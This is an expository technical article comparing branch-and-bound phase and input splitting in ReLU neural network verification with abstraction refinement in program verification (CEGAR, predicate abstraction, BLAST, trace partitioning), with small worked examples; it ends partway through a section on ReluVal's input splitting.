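# Branch-and-bound splitting in neural network verification as abstraction refinement

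## Verifying a ReLU network, and abstraction refinement for programs

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a stated condition on every input in some region. The region usually contains infinitely many points, so testing a sample of them is not enough. For networks built from the ReLU activation function, most verifiers that can in principle settle every such question combine approximation with case analysis. They compute a quick-to-compute over-approximation of the network's possible outputs, and if it is too coarse to yield a proof, they split the problem into smaller ones and approximate again. Researchers who verify ordinary software have used a similar procedure, called abstraction refinement, since about 2000. Whether the two are the same technique depends on the details of both.

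### The verification question

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each neuron computes a pre-activation z, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and then applies an activation function to z. The ReLU function returns max(0, z). Given a network f, an input region C and a condition P on outputs, the verifier must show that P(f(x)) holds for every x in C. In the usual example, robustness, C contains every image that differs from a given one by at most ε in each pixel, and P requires the correct label to keep the highest score.

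Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reduce all such conditions to one form. They append layers to the network so that it outputs a single number that is positive exactly when the condition holds. For a condition c·y > d on the outputs y, that number is c·y − d. The verifier then only has to determine the sign of the number's minimum over C. If the minimum is positive, the condition holds for every input in C. If not, then any input in C where the number is zero or negative is a counterexample.

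The ReLU has two linear pieces, and a neuron's phase is the piece that applies to it. In the active phase z is at least 0 and the neuron outputs z, while in the inactive phase z is at most 0 and the output is 0. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a three-neuron network that computes the larger of two numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

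The last two terms together equal x₂. The first neuron adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂ when it is active, and nothing when it is inactive. Suppose x₁ ranges over [0, 1] and x₂ over [2, 3]. Then x₁ − x₂ lies between −3 and −1, so the first neuron stays inactive and the network is the linear function x₂ on this region. If x₁ ranges over [0, 3] instead, x₁ − x₂ lies between −3 and 1 and the neuron is unstable, meaning its bounds allow both phases.

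Unstable neurons are what makes exact verification hard. Write a for a neuron's output. Once a verifier has fixed every phase, each neuron contributes only linear constraints (z ≥ 0 and a = z, or z ≤ 0 and a = 0), and a linear program decides whether any input in the region violates the property. Linear programs take polynomial time, but n unstable neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that the search for a violating input is NP-complete. It belongs to NP because one can guess a phase for every neuron and solve the linear program that results. For hardness they encode 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a Boolean formula whose clauses have three literals each. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

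1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

equals 1 if at least one of the three literals is true and 0 if none is. Adding these values over all clauses, and requiring the total to equal the number of clauses, forces every clause to hold. Other neurons must keep the inputs from taking values strictly between 0 and 1. An earlier proof by Katz and colleagues, from 2017, went wrong at this point, and Sälzer and Lange repair it.

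They also show that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. But if a constant bounds the number of ReLUs, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs there are, so the difficulty lies in choosing the ReLUs' phases.

### Relaxation and branch and bound

A verifier can put off that choice by replacing each unstable ReLU with a simpler set that contains it. The first step is to find bounds l and u on z, for instance by interval arithmetic, which pushes the input ranges through the network one layer at a time. For l negative and u positive, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, uses three constraints:

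a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

They bound a triangle in the plane of z and a, with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, and it is usually called the triangle relaxation.

The triangle can also be derived from an exact encoding of the phases, which Bunel and colleagues take from work on integer programming. Let δ be 1 for active and 0 for inactive, and require a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ). These constraints force a = 0 when δ = 0 and a = z when δ = 1. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the last two inequalities leaves a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the slanted side of the triangle. The relaxation therefore drops the requirement that a neuron be in one phase or the other.

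Replacing each unstable ReLU with a triangle turns the whole network into a single linear program, which *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) describes as sound but incomplete. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) defines a proof method as sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A relaxation contains every real behaviour of the network, so a proof about the relaxation also holds for the network. It also contains impossible behaviours, which can block the proof of a true property. Many tools instead use bound propagation, which computes linear or interval bounds layer by layer without a general solver. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) describes a variant that propagates linear bounding functions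 backward from the output to the input.

Bollig's network shows the loss. Suppose x₁ ranges over [0, 3] and x₂ over [2, 3], and we want to prove that the output stays below 3.5. This is true because the network outputs the larger of the two numbers, which never exceeds 3. On this region the output is a + x₂, where a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Interval bounds place a between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 4. The triangle gives a ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 3)/4, which lowers the output bound to 3.75, still too high to prove the property. The linear program reaches 3.75 at x₁ = x₂ = 3 by setting a to 0.75, whereas the real neuron outputs 0 there.

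Branch and bound is the general remedy. It is a scheme from optimization that bounds a problem and, where the bound is too weak, splits the problem into parts and repeats. In the form that Bunel and colleagues give for verification, it runs roughly like this:

1. Put the original problem on a list of open subproblems.
2. Take a subproblem from the list. If the list is empty, report that the property holds.
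3. Compute a lower bound on the output over this subproblem, usually by minimizing over a relaxation.
4. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise search for a real input that violates the property, and if one turns up, report it and stop.
6. Otherwise split the subproblem, put the parts on the list, and return to step 2.

Step 6 allows two kinds of split. A phase split creates two subproblems, one in which a chosen unstable neuron is active and one in which it is inactive. An input split divides the input region into smaller parts. A branching heuristic chooses which neuron or input dimension to split, and much of the practical difference between verifiers comes from this heuristic.

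In the example, a single phase split is enough. The output is x₁ when the first neuron is active and x₂ when it is inactive, and neither exceeds 3. Input splitting also works, but it takes two splits. Splitting the range of x₁ at 1.5 verifies the lower half, where the neuron is always inactive, but leaves a bound of 3.6 on the upper half. A second split at 2.25 brings every bound below 3.5.

Phase splits make the procedure complete, provided that it finds an exact solution to the linear program when no unstable neuron remains. There are finitely many neurons to split on, so the loop must end, though in the worst case it visits every combination of phases. Bunel and colleagues showed that several existing verifiers were instances of this scheme, including Reluplex (Katz and colleagues) and Planet (Ehlers). Both came from satisfiability solving, where researchers did not use the term "branch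 and bound".

### Counterexample-guided refinement

Program verification also faces exponential growth, because a model checker explores the reachable states of a system exhaustively and the number of states multiplies with every variable. Abstraction shrinks the problem by treating many concrete states as one abstract state. An abstract state can step to another whenever some concrete state in the first can step to some concrete state in the second, so the abstract system has every behaviour of the real one and usually more. The properties that matter here must hold along all executions, so proving one for the abstract system also proves it for the real one.

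A failed proof is harder to interpret. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a traffic light that cycles from red to green to yellow and back to red. The real light always returns to red. If we merge green and yellow into one abstract state, "go", the real step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself, so the abstract light can stay in "go" for ever. A model checker would report the endless run red, go, go, … as a violation. This abstract counterexample is spurious, since no real run corresponds to it.

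Their method, CEGAR, applies this observation in a loop. The tool builds an initial abstraction from the conditions in the program text and model-checks it. If the property holds, the tool has a proof and stops. Otherwise, it tries to replay the abstract counterexample on the real system, and the error is real if the replay succeeds. If the replay fails, the tool finds the shortest prefix of the counterexample that no real run can follow, and splits the last abstract state in that prefix to eliminate the spurious run. It then checks the new abstraction.

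In CEGAR, a counterexample that fails to replay shows that the abstraction is too coarse, and the point where the replay fails shows where to refine it. There may be many ways to split the state that caused the failure. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest adequate split is NP-hard, so they use a polynomial-time heuristic. On a Fujitsu hardware design with about 500 latches, which two existing model checkers could not verify, their tool abstracted 144 variables, refined three times and found a subtle error.

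The vocabulary carries over easily to networks. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) describes the same loop for network queries, using neuron merging as the abstraction. In the example above, the point x₁ = x₂ = 3 with a = 0.75 is an abstract counterexample of the triangle relaxation, and running the network on that input shows that it is spurious. For both programs and networks, showing that a counterexample is spurious rules out only that counterexample, and the property may still fail elsewhere.

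### Predicates

CEGAR does not specify how to describe the abstract states. The most influential method for software is predicate abstraction, which Graf and Saidi (1997) introduced in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*. It uses a finite set of predicates, which are logical conditions on the program's variables, and describes each state only by which predicates are true. With k predicates there are at most 2ᵏ complete descriptions, even if the variables range over infinitely many values.

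Graf and Saidi use the theorem prover PVS to find where a program step leads from an abstract state. For each predicate, the prover tries to show that it must be true after the step and, if that fails, that it must be false. If neither proof succeeds, the abstraction leaves the predicate's value open, so a weak prover makes the abstraction coarser but still sound.

Refinement means adding predicates. Graf and Saidi left this to the user, but advised starting with the guards, the conditions that decide which step a program may take. They tried the method on the alternating bit protocol, which delivers messages over an unreliable channel and should never let the receiver fall more than one message behind. Predicates from the guards gave a graph of 5 abstract states after 34 proof attempts and 68 seconds, but the graph did not establish this property. They established it by adding one more predicate,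 that the last message sent is the head of the sender's list.

A program of a few lines is enough to show what a predicate contributes. Let x start anywhere in [−1, 1]:

- b := (x ≥ 0)
- if b then y := x else y := −x
- assert y ≥ 0

The program computes the absolute value of x, so the assertion always holds. An analysis that uses only intervals keeps one range per variable. After the first line, x is in [−1, 1] and b may be true or false. In the "then" branch b is true, but the range of x is still [−1, 1], so y gets the range [−1, 1]. The "else" branch gives the same range, and the proof fails. An abstract counterexample is x = −1 with b true, which leads to y = −1. Running the program from x = −1 makes b false and y equal to 1, so the counterexample is spurious.

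The replay goes wrong at the first line, where the intervals record the possible values of x and b but not that b is true exactly when x ≥ 0. Adding the predicate x ≥ 0 splits the analysis after that line into two cases, one where b is true and x lies in [0, 1] and one where b is false and x lies in [−1, 0). The "then" branch now receives only the first case and gives y the range [0, 1], while the "else" branch receives only the second and gives y the range (0, 1]. The assertion holds in both. Graf and Saidi's advice about guards would have led to the same predicate, since the guard b is a name for x ≥ 0.

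### Lazy abstraction

A tool that follows the basic loop exactly does a lot of unnecessary work. It keeps one global set of predicates, so it tracks a predicate everywhere even if only one part of the program needs it, and it rebuilds and rechecks the whole abstract model after each refinement. Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2002), in *Lazy Abstraction*, avoided both problems in BLAST, their verifier for C programs.

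BLAST explores the program as a search tree. Each node represents a program location and has its own set of predicates and a reachable region, which is a formula over those predicates that over-approximates the states in which execution can arrive there. When the search reaches an error location, BLAST works backward along the path. At each node, it computes the states from which the rest of the path would actually end in the error and checks whether they overlap with the node's reachable region. If they overlap at every node up to the root, the error is real. Otherwise, the first node on the way up where they don't overlap is the pivot. A theorem prover proves that the overlap is empty, and the predicates in that proof are the ones the abstraction lacked. BLAST adds them only from the pivot onward.

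Their running example is a C function that must never acquire a lock it already holds or release one it does not hold. The function begins with a choice between two pieces of code. In one piece, a loop copies a variable `new` into `old`, sometimes releases the lock and increments `new`, and exits once the two are equal. The first search tracks only whether the lock is held, and it finds a path that releases the lock, leaves the loop immediately and releases the lock again. The path is spurious because after the increment the two variables differ and the loop cannot exit. Adding the predicate `new = old` from the pivot onward is enough to prove that whole subtree safe. The other piece of code needs a different predicate, on the variable `got_lock`. BLAST adds it there, and the finished subtree keeps its proof and its own predicates.

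"Lazy" means that the tool refines the abstraction only where a proof has failed and only as much as needed to fix the failure, leaving finished parts of the search unchanged. The completed proof is, in the words of Henzinger and colleagues, "an abstract model whose predicates change from state to state". For example, suppose the lines of the absolute-value program formed one arm of a larger conditional, and intervals were enough to verify the other arm. A lazy verifier would track x ≥ 0 only in the first arm.

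The search also saves work by covering. If the tool reaches a program location with a region that lies inside the region of a node it has already explored there, any error reachable from the new node is also reachable from the old one. The tool therefore marks the new node as covered and does not search beneath it. This is how the method handles loops. In the lock example, the search returns to the head of the loop with the lock free and one extra fact about `new` and `old`. The region from the earlier visit required only that the lock be free, so it covers the new one. Covering also works across subtrees. The second piece of code flows into the loop of the first with the lock free, and BLAST stops there because it has already verified that case. When a refinement changes part of the tree, the tool has to reopen nodes it marked as covered after processing the pivot, because they may no longer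 be covered.

None of this guarantees that the search ends. For programs in general, it is undecidable whether a finite set of predicates sufficient for a proof exists. Henzinger and colleagues give a small program on which BLAST would refine forever if it always kept the subtree below the pivot.

A network verifier that performs a phase split or an input split also works on a single subproblem whose bound was too weak, while the subproblems it has already discarded stay discarded. Whether this is the same as adding a predicate from the pivot onward depends on what each verifier abstracts, what fact a split adds, how the verifier picks the split, and whether a spurious counterexample influences that choice.

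## How a ReLU split acts as a predicate: a two-neuron example

A network with a single unstable neuron is enough to check the comparison in detail. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use one with two inputs, x and y, which both range over [0, 1], and two ReLU neurons whose outputs it adds:

output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x)

The first neuron is always active and contributes x, so the network computes max(x, y), as Bollig's does. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.

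Write z for y − x and a for the second neuron's output. Since z lies between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives a ≤ (z + 1)/2, which bounds the output by

x + (y − x + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2

This reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, so the proof fails. At that point z is 0 and the relaxation sets a to 0.5. The real neuron outputs 0 there and the real network outputs 1, so the counterexample is spurious.

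Now split on the second neuron's phase. If it is active, y − x ≥ 0 and a = y − x, so the output is x + (y − x) = y. If it is inactive, a = 0 and the output is x. Neither exceeds 1, and the proof is complete after one split. (Cutting the ranges of x and y separately works badly here, because no such cut follows the line y = x.)

The network can also be written as a program:

- if y − x ≥ 0 then a := y − x else a := 0
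- output := x + a
- assert output ≤ 1

In the plane of z and a, the "then" branch produces the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the "else" branch produces the segment from (−1, 0) to (0, 0). The smallest convex set containing both segments is the triangle relaxation. A program analyzer would get the same triangle by treating each branch exactly and then merging the results into one convex set, whereas the phase split keeps the branches separate until the assertion. The triangle loses the link between a and the sign of y − x. As in the absolute-value program, the missing predicate is the guard of the conditional.

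### What corresponds to what

The table sets the parts of lazy abstraction, as BLAST implements it, beside the parts of a phase-splitting verifier.

| | BLAST | Phase splitting | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract state | A program location, its predicates and its reachable region | The input region and the phases fixed so far | The unit square with y − x ≥ 0 |
| Abstract computation | Working out the effect of each program step on the region | Bounding the output over the relaxation | output ≤ y |
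| Predicate | A condition on program variables | z ≥ 0 for one neuron | y − x ≥ 0 |
| Local refinement | New predicates from the pivot onward | One more phase condition in one subproblem | Two halves of the square, each with its own condition |

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, define the second column formally. A "ReLU specification" is a set of conditions, which they call predicates, with at most one per neuron. Each requires that neuron's pre-activation to be either at least 0 or below 0. The empty set stands for the original problem. One specification refines another if it contains all of the other's predicates and at least one more. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the same definition.

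In the example, {y − x ≥ 0} and {y − x < 0} both refine the empty set, and neither refines the other. Adding the condition x ≥ 0 on the first neuron also counts as a refinement, although every input satisfies it and the bound stays the same. Verifiers avoid such refinements by computing bounds first. In each subproblem, they look for ReLUs whose bounds allow only one phase and never branch on them (*Learning to Split*, 2025).

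The two-neuron network is too small to show different predicates in different places, but adding a third input, w, is enough. If m is the first network's output, the larger network computes m + ReLU(w − m), which is the largest of the three inputs. Neurons that stay active can carry m and w forward to the next layer. The inputs x and w range over [0, 1] and y ranges over [0, 2], and the property to prove is that the output is at most 2.

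The first attempt fails, because at x = 1 and y = 2 the relaxation lets m reach 7/3. Splitting on y − x gives two subproblems:

- If the second neuron is inactive, m = x. The triangle for the third neuron bounds the output by (x + w + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5, so this subproblem is finished.
- If the second neuron is active, m = y. The third neuron's pre-activation w − y lies between −2 and 1, and its triangle bounds the output by (2y + w + 2)/3. That reaches 7/3 at y = 2 and w = 1, so this subproblem needs another split.

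Splitting the active case on w − y leaves an output of w in one half and y in the other, and both are at most 2. The finished tree has three leaves. One has a condition on the second neuron only, and the third neuron still has its triangle relaxation there. The other two have conditions on both neurons. Henzinger and colleagues described this pattern for programs, where the set of predicates varies across the finished proof.

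The trees differ in what their nodes and edges represent. In BLAST, an edge is a step of the program, so the tool can add a predicate partway along a path and keep its results above that point. In a branch-and-bound tree, each node covers the network from input to output, and an edge is a split. The verifier has to bound the network again for each child, but it can reuse the parent's bounds because they remain valid on the smaller problem.

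### Why a split makes progress

CEGAR refines an abstraction to eliminate the spurious counterexample it has just found. A phase split does the same under a precise condition.

A verifier can bound a subproblem with a linear program whose variables are the inputs and, for every neuron j, the pre-activation zⱼ and output aⱼ. If neuron j is stable or already split, the constraints fix its phase. Otherwise, they confine the pair (zⱼ, aⱼ) to a triangle. An abstract counterexample is a set of values for these variables that satisfies every constraint and violates the property.

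Splitting on neuron j removes this point from both children exactly when aⱼ ≠ ReLU(zⱼ) there. The active child adds the constraints zⱼ ≥ 0 and aⱼ = zⱼ, while the inactive child adds zⱼ ≤ 0 and aⱼ = 0. Either pair implies aⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ), so a point where aⱼ ≠ ReLU(zⱼ) is in neither child. If aⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ), then either zⱼ ≥ 0 and aⱼ = zⱼ, so the point is in the active child, or zⱼ < 0 and aⱼ = 0, so it is in the inactive child.

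A spurious counterexample always has at least one neuron where aⱼ differs from ReLU(zⱼ). If the two were equal at every neuron, the first layer's outputs would match the real network's, because its pre-activations depend only on the inputs. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the network's output. The real network would therefore violate the property on this input, and the counterexample would not be spurious. The verifier can still split any neuron where the two values differ, because the constraints on stable and already split neurons force aⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ).

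At the spurious point in the two-neuron network, the second neuron has z = 0 and a = 0.5 instead of a = ReLU(0) = 0, so splitting on this neuron removes the point from both subproblems. Splitting on a neuron where a = ReLU(z) would leave the point in one subproblem, and the verifier could return it again.

The word "exactly" applies only if the children differ from the parent in nothing but the constraints on neuron j. Verifiers usually recompute bounds for other neurons too, which can only remove more points. The effect is often large. Suppose we replace the second neuron with two identical copies, each with weight one half, and split on one of them. If the verifier keeps the old bounds of −1 and 1 for the other copy, the output bound falls only from 1.5 to 1.25 in both children. If it instead infers the sign of y − x from the split, the other copy becomes stable and the bound falls to 1.

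Removing a point may not improve the bound. For example, a neuron that feeds into the output with weight zero can have a large gap between aⱼ and ReLU(zⱼ). Splitting on it removes the current counterexample, but another point that differs only in aⱼ violates the property by just as much. A good branching heuristic therefore has to consider a neuron's influence on the output as well as its gap.

The same argument shows why the search ends with an answer. The search has at most 2ᴺ leaves for N unstable neurons, and in a leaf where every phase is fixed, no neuron can have a gap, so any remaining counterexample is real. Zhang and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that their version of branch and bound is sound and complete.

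For this to work, the verifier must enforce the phase conditions, not just substitute the matching linear piece. The two-neuron network's output is always at least x. In the active child the output is y, so the verifier checks this property by finding the minimum of y − x. The minimum is 0 over the part of the square where y ≥ x, but −1 over the whole square, at x = 1 and y = 0, which belongs to the inactive child. A verifier that ignored the condition would report a false alarm and have no neuron left to split. It would also violate Zhang and colleagues' assumption that the bounding step never gives a smaller problem a larger over-approximation.

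Not every split makes a neuron exact. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) verify global robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs in a region to give similar outputs. They analyze two copies of the network together and split on the sign of the difference between the copies' pre-activations at a neuron. If that difference is 2, the difference between the neuron's two outputs can still be anything from 0, when both copies are inactive, to 2, when both are active. Each half of the split therefore still needs a relaxation, and the method remains incomplete. Even so, in time-limited tests on 817 problems, it solved more problems and took less time than splitting on ordinary phases, which guarantees an eventual proof.

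### A fixed list of predicates: SAT solvers and trace partitioning

BLAST gets its predicates from the proof that a path is impossible. A phase-splitting verifier has a fixed list of predicates, zⱼ ≥ 0 for each neuron, and chooses only where to use each one. This makes it more like a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a Boolean formula, than like BLAST.

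*Satisfiability Solvers are Static Analysers* (D'Silva, Haller and Kroening) describes such solvers using abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis in which a tool computes with over-approximate values instead of real ones. The abstract values here are partial assignments, which mark each variable as true, false or unknown. The solver extends a partial assignment with the unit rule: if all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the last one must be true. The paper shows that applying this rule until nothing changes is a fixed-point computation over the same abstract values that compilers use to find variables with constant values.

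The unit rule alone can miss contradictions. Their example is a formula with four clauses:

(not p or q), (p or not q), (not p or not q), (p or q)

No assignment satisfies all four clauses, but each clause has two unknown variables at the start, so the rule yields nothing. The DPLL algorithm then picks a variable and tries both values. If p is true, the first clause requires q to be true and the third requires it to be false. If p is false, the fourth clause requires q to be true and the second requires it to be false. Both cases fail, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

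In neural network terms, each neuron's phase is a Boolean variable, an unstable neuron is an unassigned variable, bound propagation replaces the unit rule, and a phase split is a decision. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses this notation, in which each neuron has a phase variable that a split sets to true or false. A SAT solver that has assigned every variable has only one candidate to check, but a network verifier that has fixed every phase still needs a linear program to search a region of inputs.

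The idea also works on numbers. In *Numeric Bounds Analysis with Conflict-Driven Learning*, D'Silva, Haller and colleagues analyze a program that sets z := x and then y := x · z, with x between −3 and 3. Intervals do not record that x and z are equal, so they give y the range [−9, 9]. Running the same analysis twice, once for x ≥ 0 and once for x < 0, gives [0, 9]. The split recovers the precision without a new kind of abstract value. Their tool also uses what it learns from a failed case to avoid enumerating the others. *Abstract Satisfaction*, a later article by D'Silva, Haller and Kroening, extends the account to SMT solvers, which combine Boolean search with reasoning about theories such as arithmetic.

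This work is the nearest precursor of the comparison between splitting and refinement, but D'Silva and colleagues also object that refinement in a SAT solver is "very different from" CEGAR. Each round of CEGAR builds a new abstraction and new rules for computing with it. A SAT solver never changes its abstract values and only reruns the same computation on smaller cases, which lets programmers optimize that computation heavily. Much of this is also true of network verifiers, which use the same bounding code on every subproblem and can run it on many subproblems at once.

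Whether the objection defeats the comparison depends on what counts as the abstraction. If the abstraction is the kind of constraint a tool can express, a phase split refines nothing, since the verifier uses linear constraints on z and a both before and after the split. But in predicate abstraction, the set of predicates in use determines the abstraction, and a phase split changes that set. This second reading seems more natural for a comparison with BLAST, which also keeps its general machinery fixed while its predicates vary. The comparison still leaves out the discovery of new predicates, which was a large part of what made BLAST useful.

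D'Silva and colleagues have their own name for what a SAT solver does when it splits, which is trace partitioning. A trace is the sequence of states in one run of a program. Mauborgne and Rival, in *Trace Partitioning in Abstract Interpretation Based Static Analyzers*, proposed dividing a program's traces into groups and approximating each group separately. In *The Trace Partitioning Abstract Domain*, Rival and Mauborgne give a short example:

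- if x < 0 then sgn := −1 else sgn := 1
- y := x / sgn

The division is safe because sgn is never 0. But when an interval analysis merges the two branches, it gives sgn the range [−1, 1], which contains 0, and raises a false alarm. If the analyzer keeps the runs through each branch separate until after the division, the alarm disappears. In both this example and the ReLU example, merging the branches adds values that neither branch can produce, such as sgn = 0 in this one and a = 0.5 at z = 0 in the ReLU one. A list of phases records which branch a run took at each neuron, so a phase split is literally a trace partition.

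Rival and Mauborgne developed the method for Astrée, an analyzer that proves the absence of runtime errors in C programs. They describe choosing the partition as difficult and crucial, because keeping every case apart requires far too much computation. Branching heuristics address the same problem for networks.

Trace partitioning needs a separate method for deciding when to partition. In *Trace Partitioning as an Optimization Problem*, Babu, Bardin and colleagues (2024) search for a partition that gives the most precise result with the fewest cases. According to BINSEC, the group behind the work, most earlier general-purpose methods chose partitions by syntactic rules or heuristics. The new search alternates between adding cases to gain precision and removing cases that turn out to be unnecessary. An ordinary branch-and-bound verifier doesn't remove unnecessary cases, so a useless split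 stays in the tree and both halves need a proof.

Leino and Logozzo (2005), in *Loop invariants on demand*, come closer to lazy abstraction. They combine a theorem prover with an abstract interpreter and compute a stronger loop invariant (a condition that holds every time the loop repeats) only when the proof needs one. The invariant can apply to only some of the program's runs, so the tool in effect partitions the runs as needed. Phase splitting likewise separates two groups of runs only after a bound has failed on their union.

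### Other differences from lazy abstraction

A feed-forward network has no loops, so a verifier doesn't need BLAST's covering to handle them. In branch and bound, the two sides of a split share at most their boundary, so one open subproblem can't contain another and there is normally nothing to cover. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a near-exception. Its tool divides the input space and records, for each part, an activation pattern that fixes the phases of some ReLUs and leaves the rest open. If a more general pattern includes a new one, the tool merges them. Learned conflicts can also avoid some of the repeated work that covering would, by carrying information from a closed branch to others.

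Without covering, the number of cases can grow quickly, because each split leaves two subproblems that both need proofs. If no subproblem closes along the way, ten levels of splits leave 1,024 of them. A program predicate can also double the cases, but a program verifier can later merge them or find that one covers another, while the halves of a phase split stay separate.

The need for proofs on both sides also limits how much search order can help. Oliva, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, first explores the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a real counterexample, judging by their depth in the tree and how badly their bounds fail. On 690 problems from two image datasets, it was up to 25 times faster than existing tools on MNIST and up to 80 times on CIFAR-10. It did especially well when the property was false, since one real counterexample ends the search. If the property is true,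 every leaf needs a proof, so changing the order saves little.

Oliva uses the failed bound to choose a subproblem, but it takes the neuron to split from an existing heuristic. Many verifiers also make limited use of counterexamples. They check whether the abstract counterexample is real, as CEGAR does, but then choose the next neuron from general estimates of how much a split would help. The progress property doesn't apply to such a choice, because the chosen neuron may have no gap at the current counterexample. The procedure still ends because the list of neurons is finite and the verifier could work through it in any order, whereas BLAST has no finite list. A counterexample can therefore save a phase-splitting verifier time, but it isn't needed for completeness.

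Hjort and Rezine's network verifier cuts the input region along lines that it computes from approximate bounds on a neuron. Its predicates therefore depend on the analysis as well as on the network, and do not come from a fixed list. Hjort and Rezine prove the procedure sound but do not guarantee that it terminates.

The last difference is that a deeper neuron's predicate may not be linear in the inputs. In the two-neuron network, the predicate y − x ≥ 0 is linear and cuts the square along a straight line. The third neuron of the larger network has the predicate w ≥ max(x, y), which is not linear, and its inactive side, where w is below x or below y, isn't convex. A verifier can still split on this neuron first, because the inactive condition can be written as w ≤ x + a, where a is the second neuron's output, and this is linear in the neuron variables. But the relaxation only confines a to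 a triangle. At x = y = 0 and w = 0.5 the third neuron is active, yet the triangle allows a to be as large as 2/3, so this input also satisfies the constraints of the inactive child. The relaxations of the two children therefore overlap, even though the predicate separates their inputs cleanly. The overlap weakens some bounds but does not make any proof unsound.

This seems a smaller problem for the analogy than it first appears. BLAST's predicates also concern intermediate values, such as `new = old` in the middle of a loop, and they could be very complicated if written as conditions on the program's inputs. The reasoning differs, though, because BLAST passes the predicate itself to a theorem prover, whereas a linear program uses relaxed versions of the neurons that feed into the predicate. Splitting an earlier neuron can remove this difference. Once the phase of y − x is fixed, the third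 neuron's predicate becomes either w ≥ x or w ≥ y, both of which are linear.

### Who has made the comparison

Papers on network verification describe splitting in terms of optimization or refinement. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses optimization terms, describing a split as adding constraints that allow tighter bounds. Other papers use refinement terms. Fukuda and colleagues introduce the standard method under the heading "BaB for Abstraction Refinement", Hjort and Rezine list abstraction refinement among their keywords, and Zhang and colleagues define the refinement order described above.

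Li, Song and Li (2026) make the connection to abstraction refinement most explicitly, in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*. They argue that branch and bound should be reformulated as a CEGAR loop, in which the verifier uses the spurious counterexample to find where the relaxation is too loose and choose the next neuron to split. They call the refinement in existing verifiers "blind" because common heuristics rank neurons by the width of their bounds or by their average effect, and make too little use of the point where the proof failed. Their paper therefore supports describing ordinary splitting as abstraction refinement, but not as counterexample-guided.

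Li and colleagues' algorithm also splits only the subproblem whose bound failed, and this local behavior distinguishes lazy abstraction from basic CEGAR. But they present the algorithm as CEGAR, and no published source appears to make the full comparison with lazy abstraction, in which phases are predicates and each leaf has its own set. The table above is therefore a reconstruction based on the refinement order of Zhang and colleagues, the account of SAT solvers by D'Silva and colleagues, and BLAST's practice of adding predicates only where a proof has failed.

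## Splitting input regions: ReluVal and DCut

An input split uses a condition on one of the network's inputs, such as x ≤ 0.5. The threshold can be any number in that input's range, whereas a phase split uses a predicate from a fixed list. Wang, Pei and colleagues built the verifier ReluVal on input splits in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018). They call the procedure iterative interval refinement because it is "in spirit similar to abstraction refinement".

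### How ReluVal bounds and splits

Plain interval arithmetic treats two neurons as independent even when they share inputs. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small steering network whose inputs are the distance x to another aircraft, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The property to prove is that the output is at most 20. Interval arithmetic gives the neurons the ranges [11, 27] and [5, 11], so the output range is [0, 22] and the proof fails. An output of 22 would need x to be 6 in one neuron and 4 in the other.

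ReluVal avoids this error with symbolic intervals. For each neuron it keeps a lower and an upper bound, both written as linear expressions in the inputs. In the steering network both neurons are always active, so the two bounds are equal and the output is exactly x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16.

No single linear expression describes the output of an unstable ReLU, so ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0 and the upper one with the largest value it can take, a step called concretization. The resulting constant bounds are looser than the triangle relaxation. In the two-neuron network for max(x, y), they give 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and an output of at most x + 1. That bound reaches 2, no better than plain intervals, while the triangle relaxation gives 1.5.

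If the output range is too wide for a proof, ReluVal runs the network on a sample point, by default the midpoint of the region, and reports a counterexample if the property fails there. Otherwise it halves the range of one input and analyzes both halves. To choose the input, it computes a range for the output's derivative with respect to each input by working backward through the network, using a slope of 0 for each inactive ReLU, 1 for each active one and the interval [0, 1] for each unstable one. It then multiplies the largest absolute value in each derivative's range by the width of that input's interval, and splits the input with the highest product.

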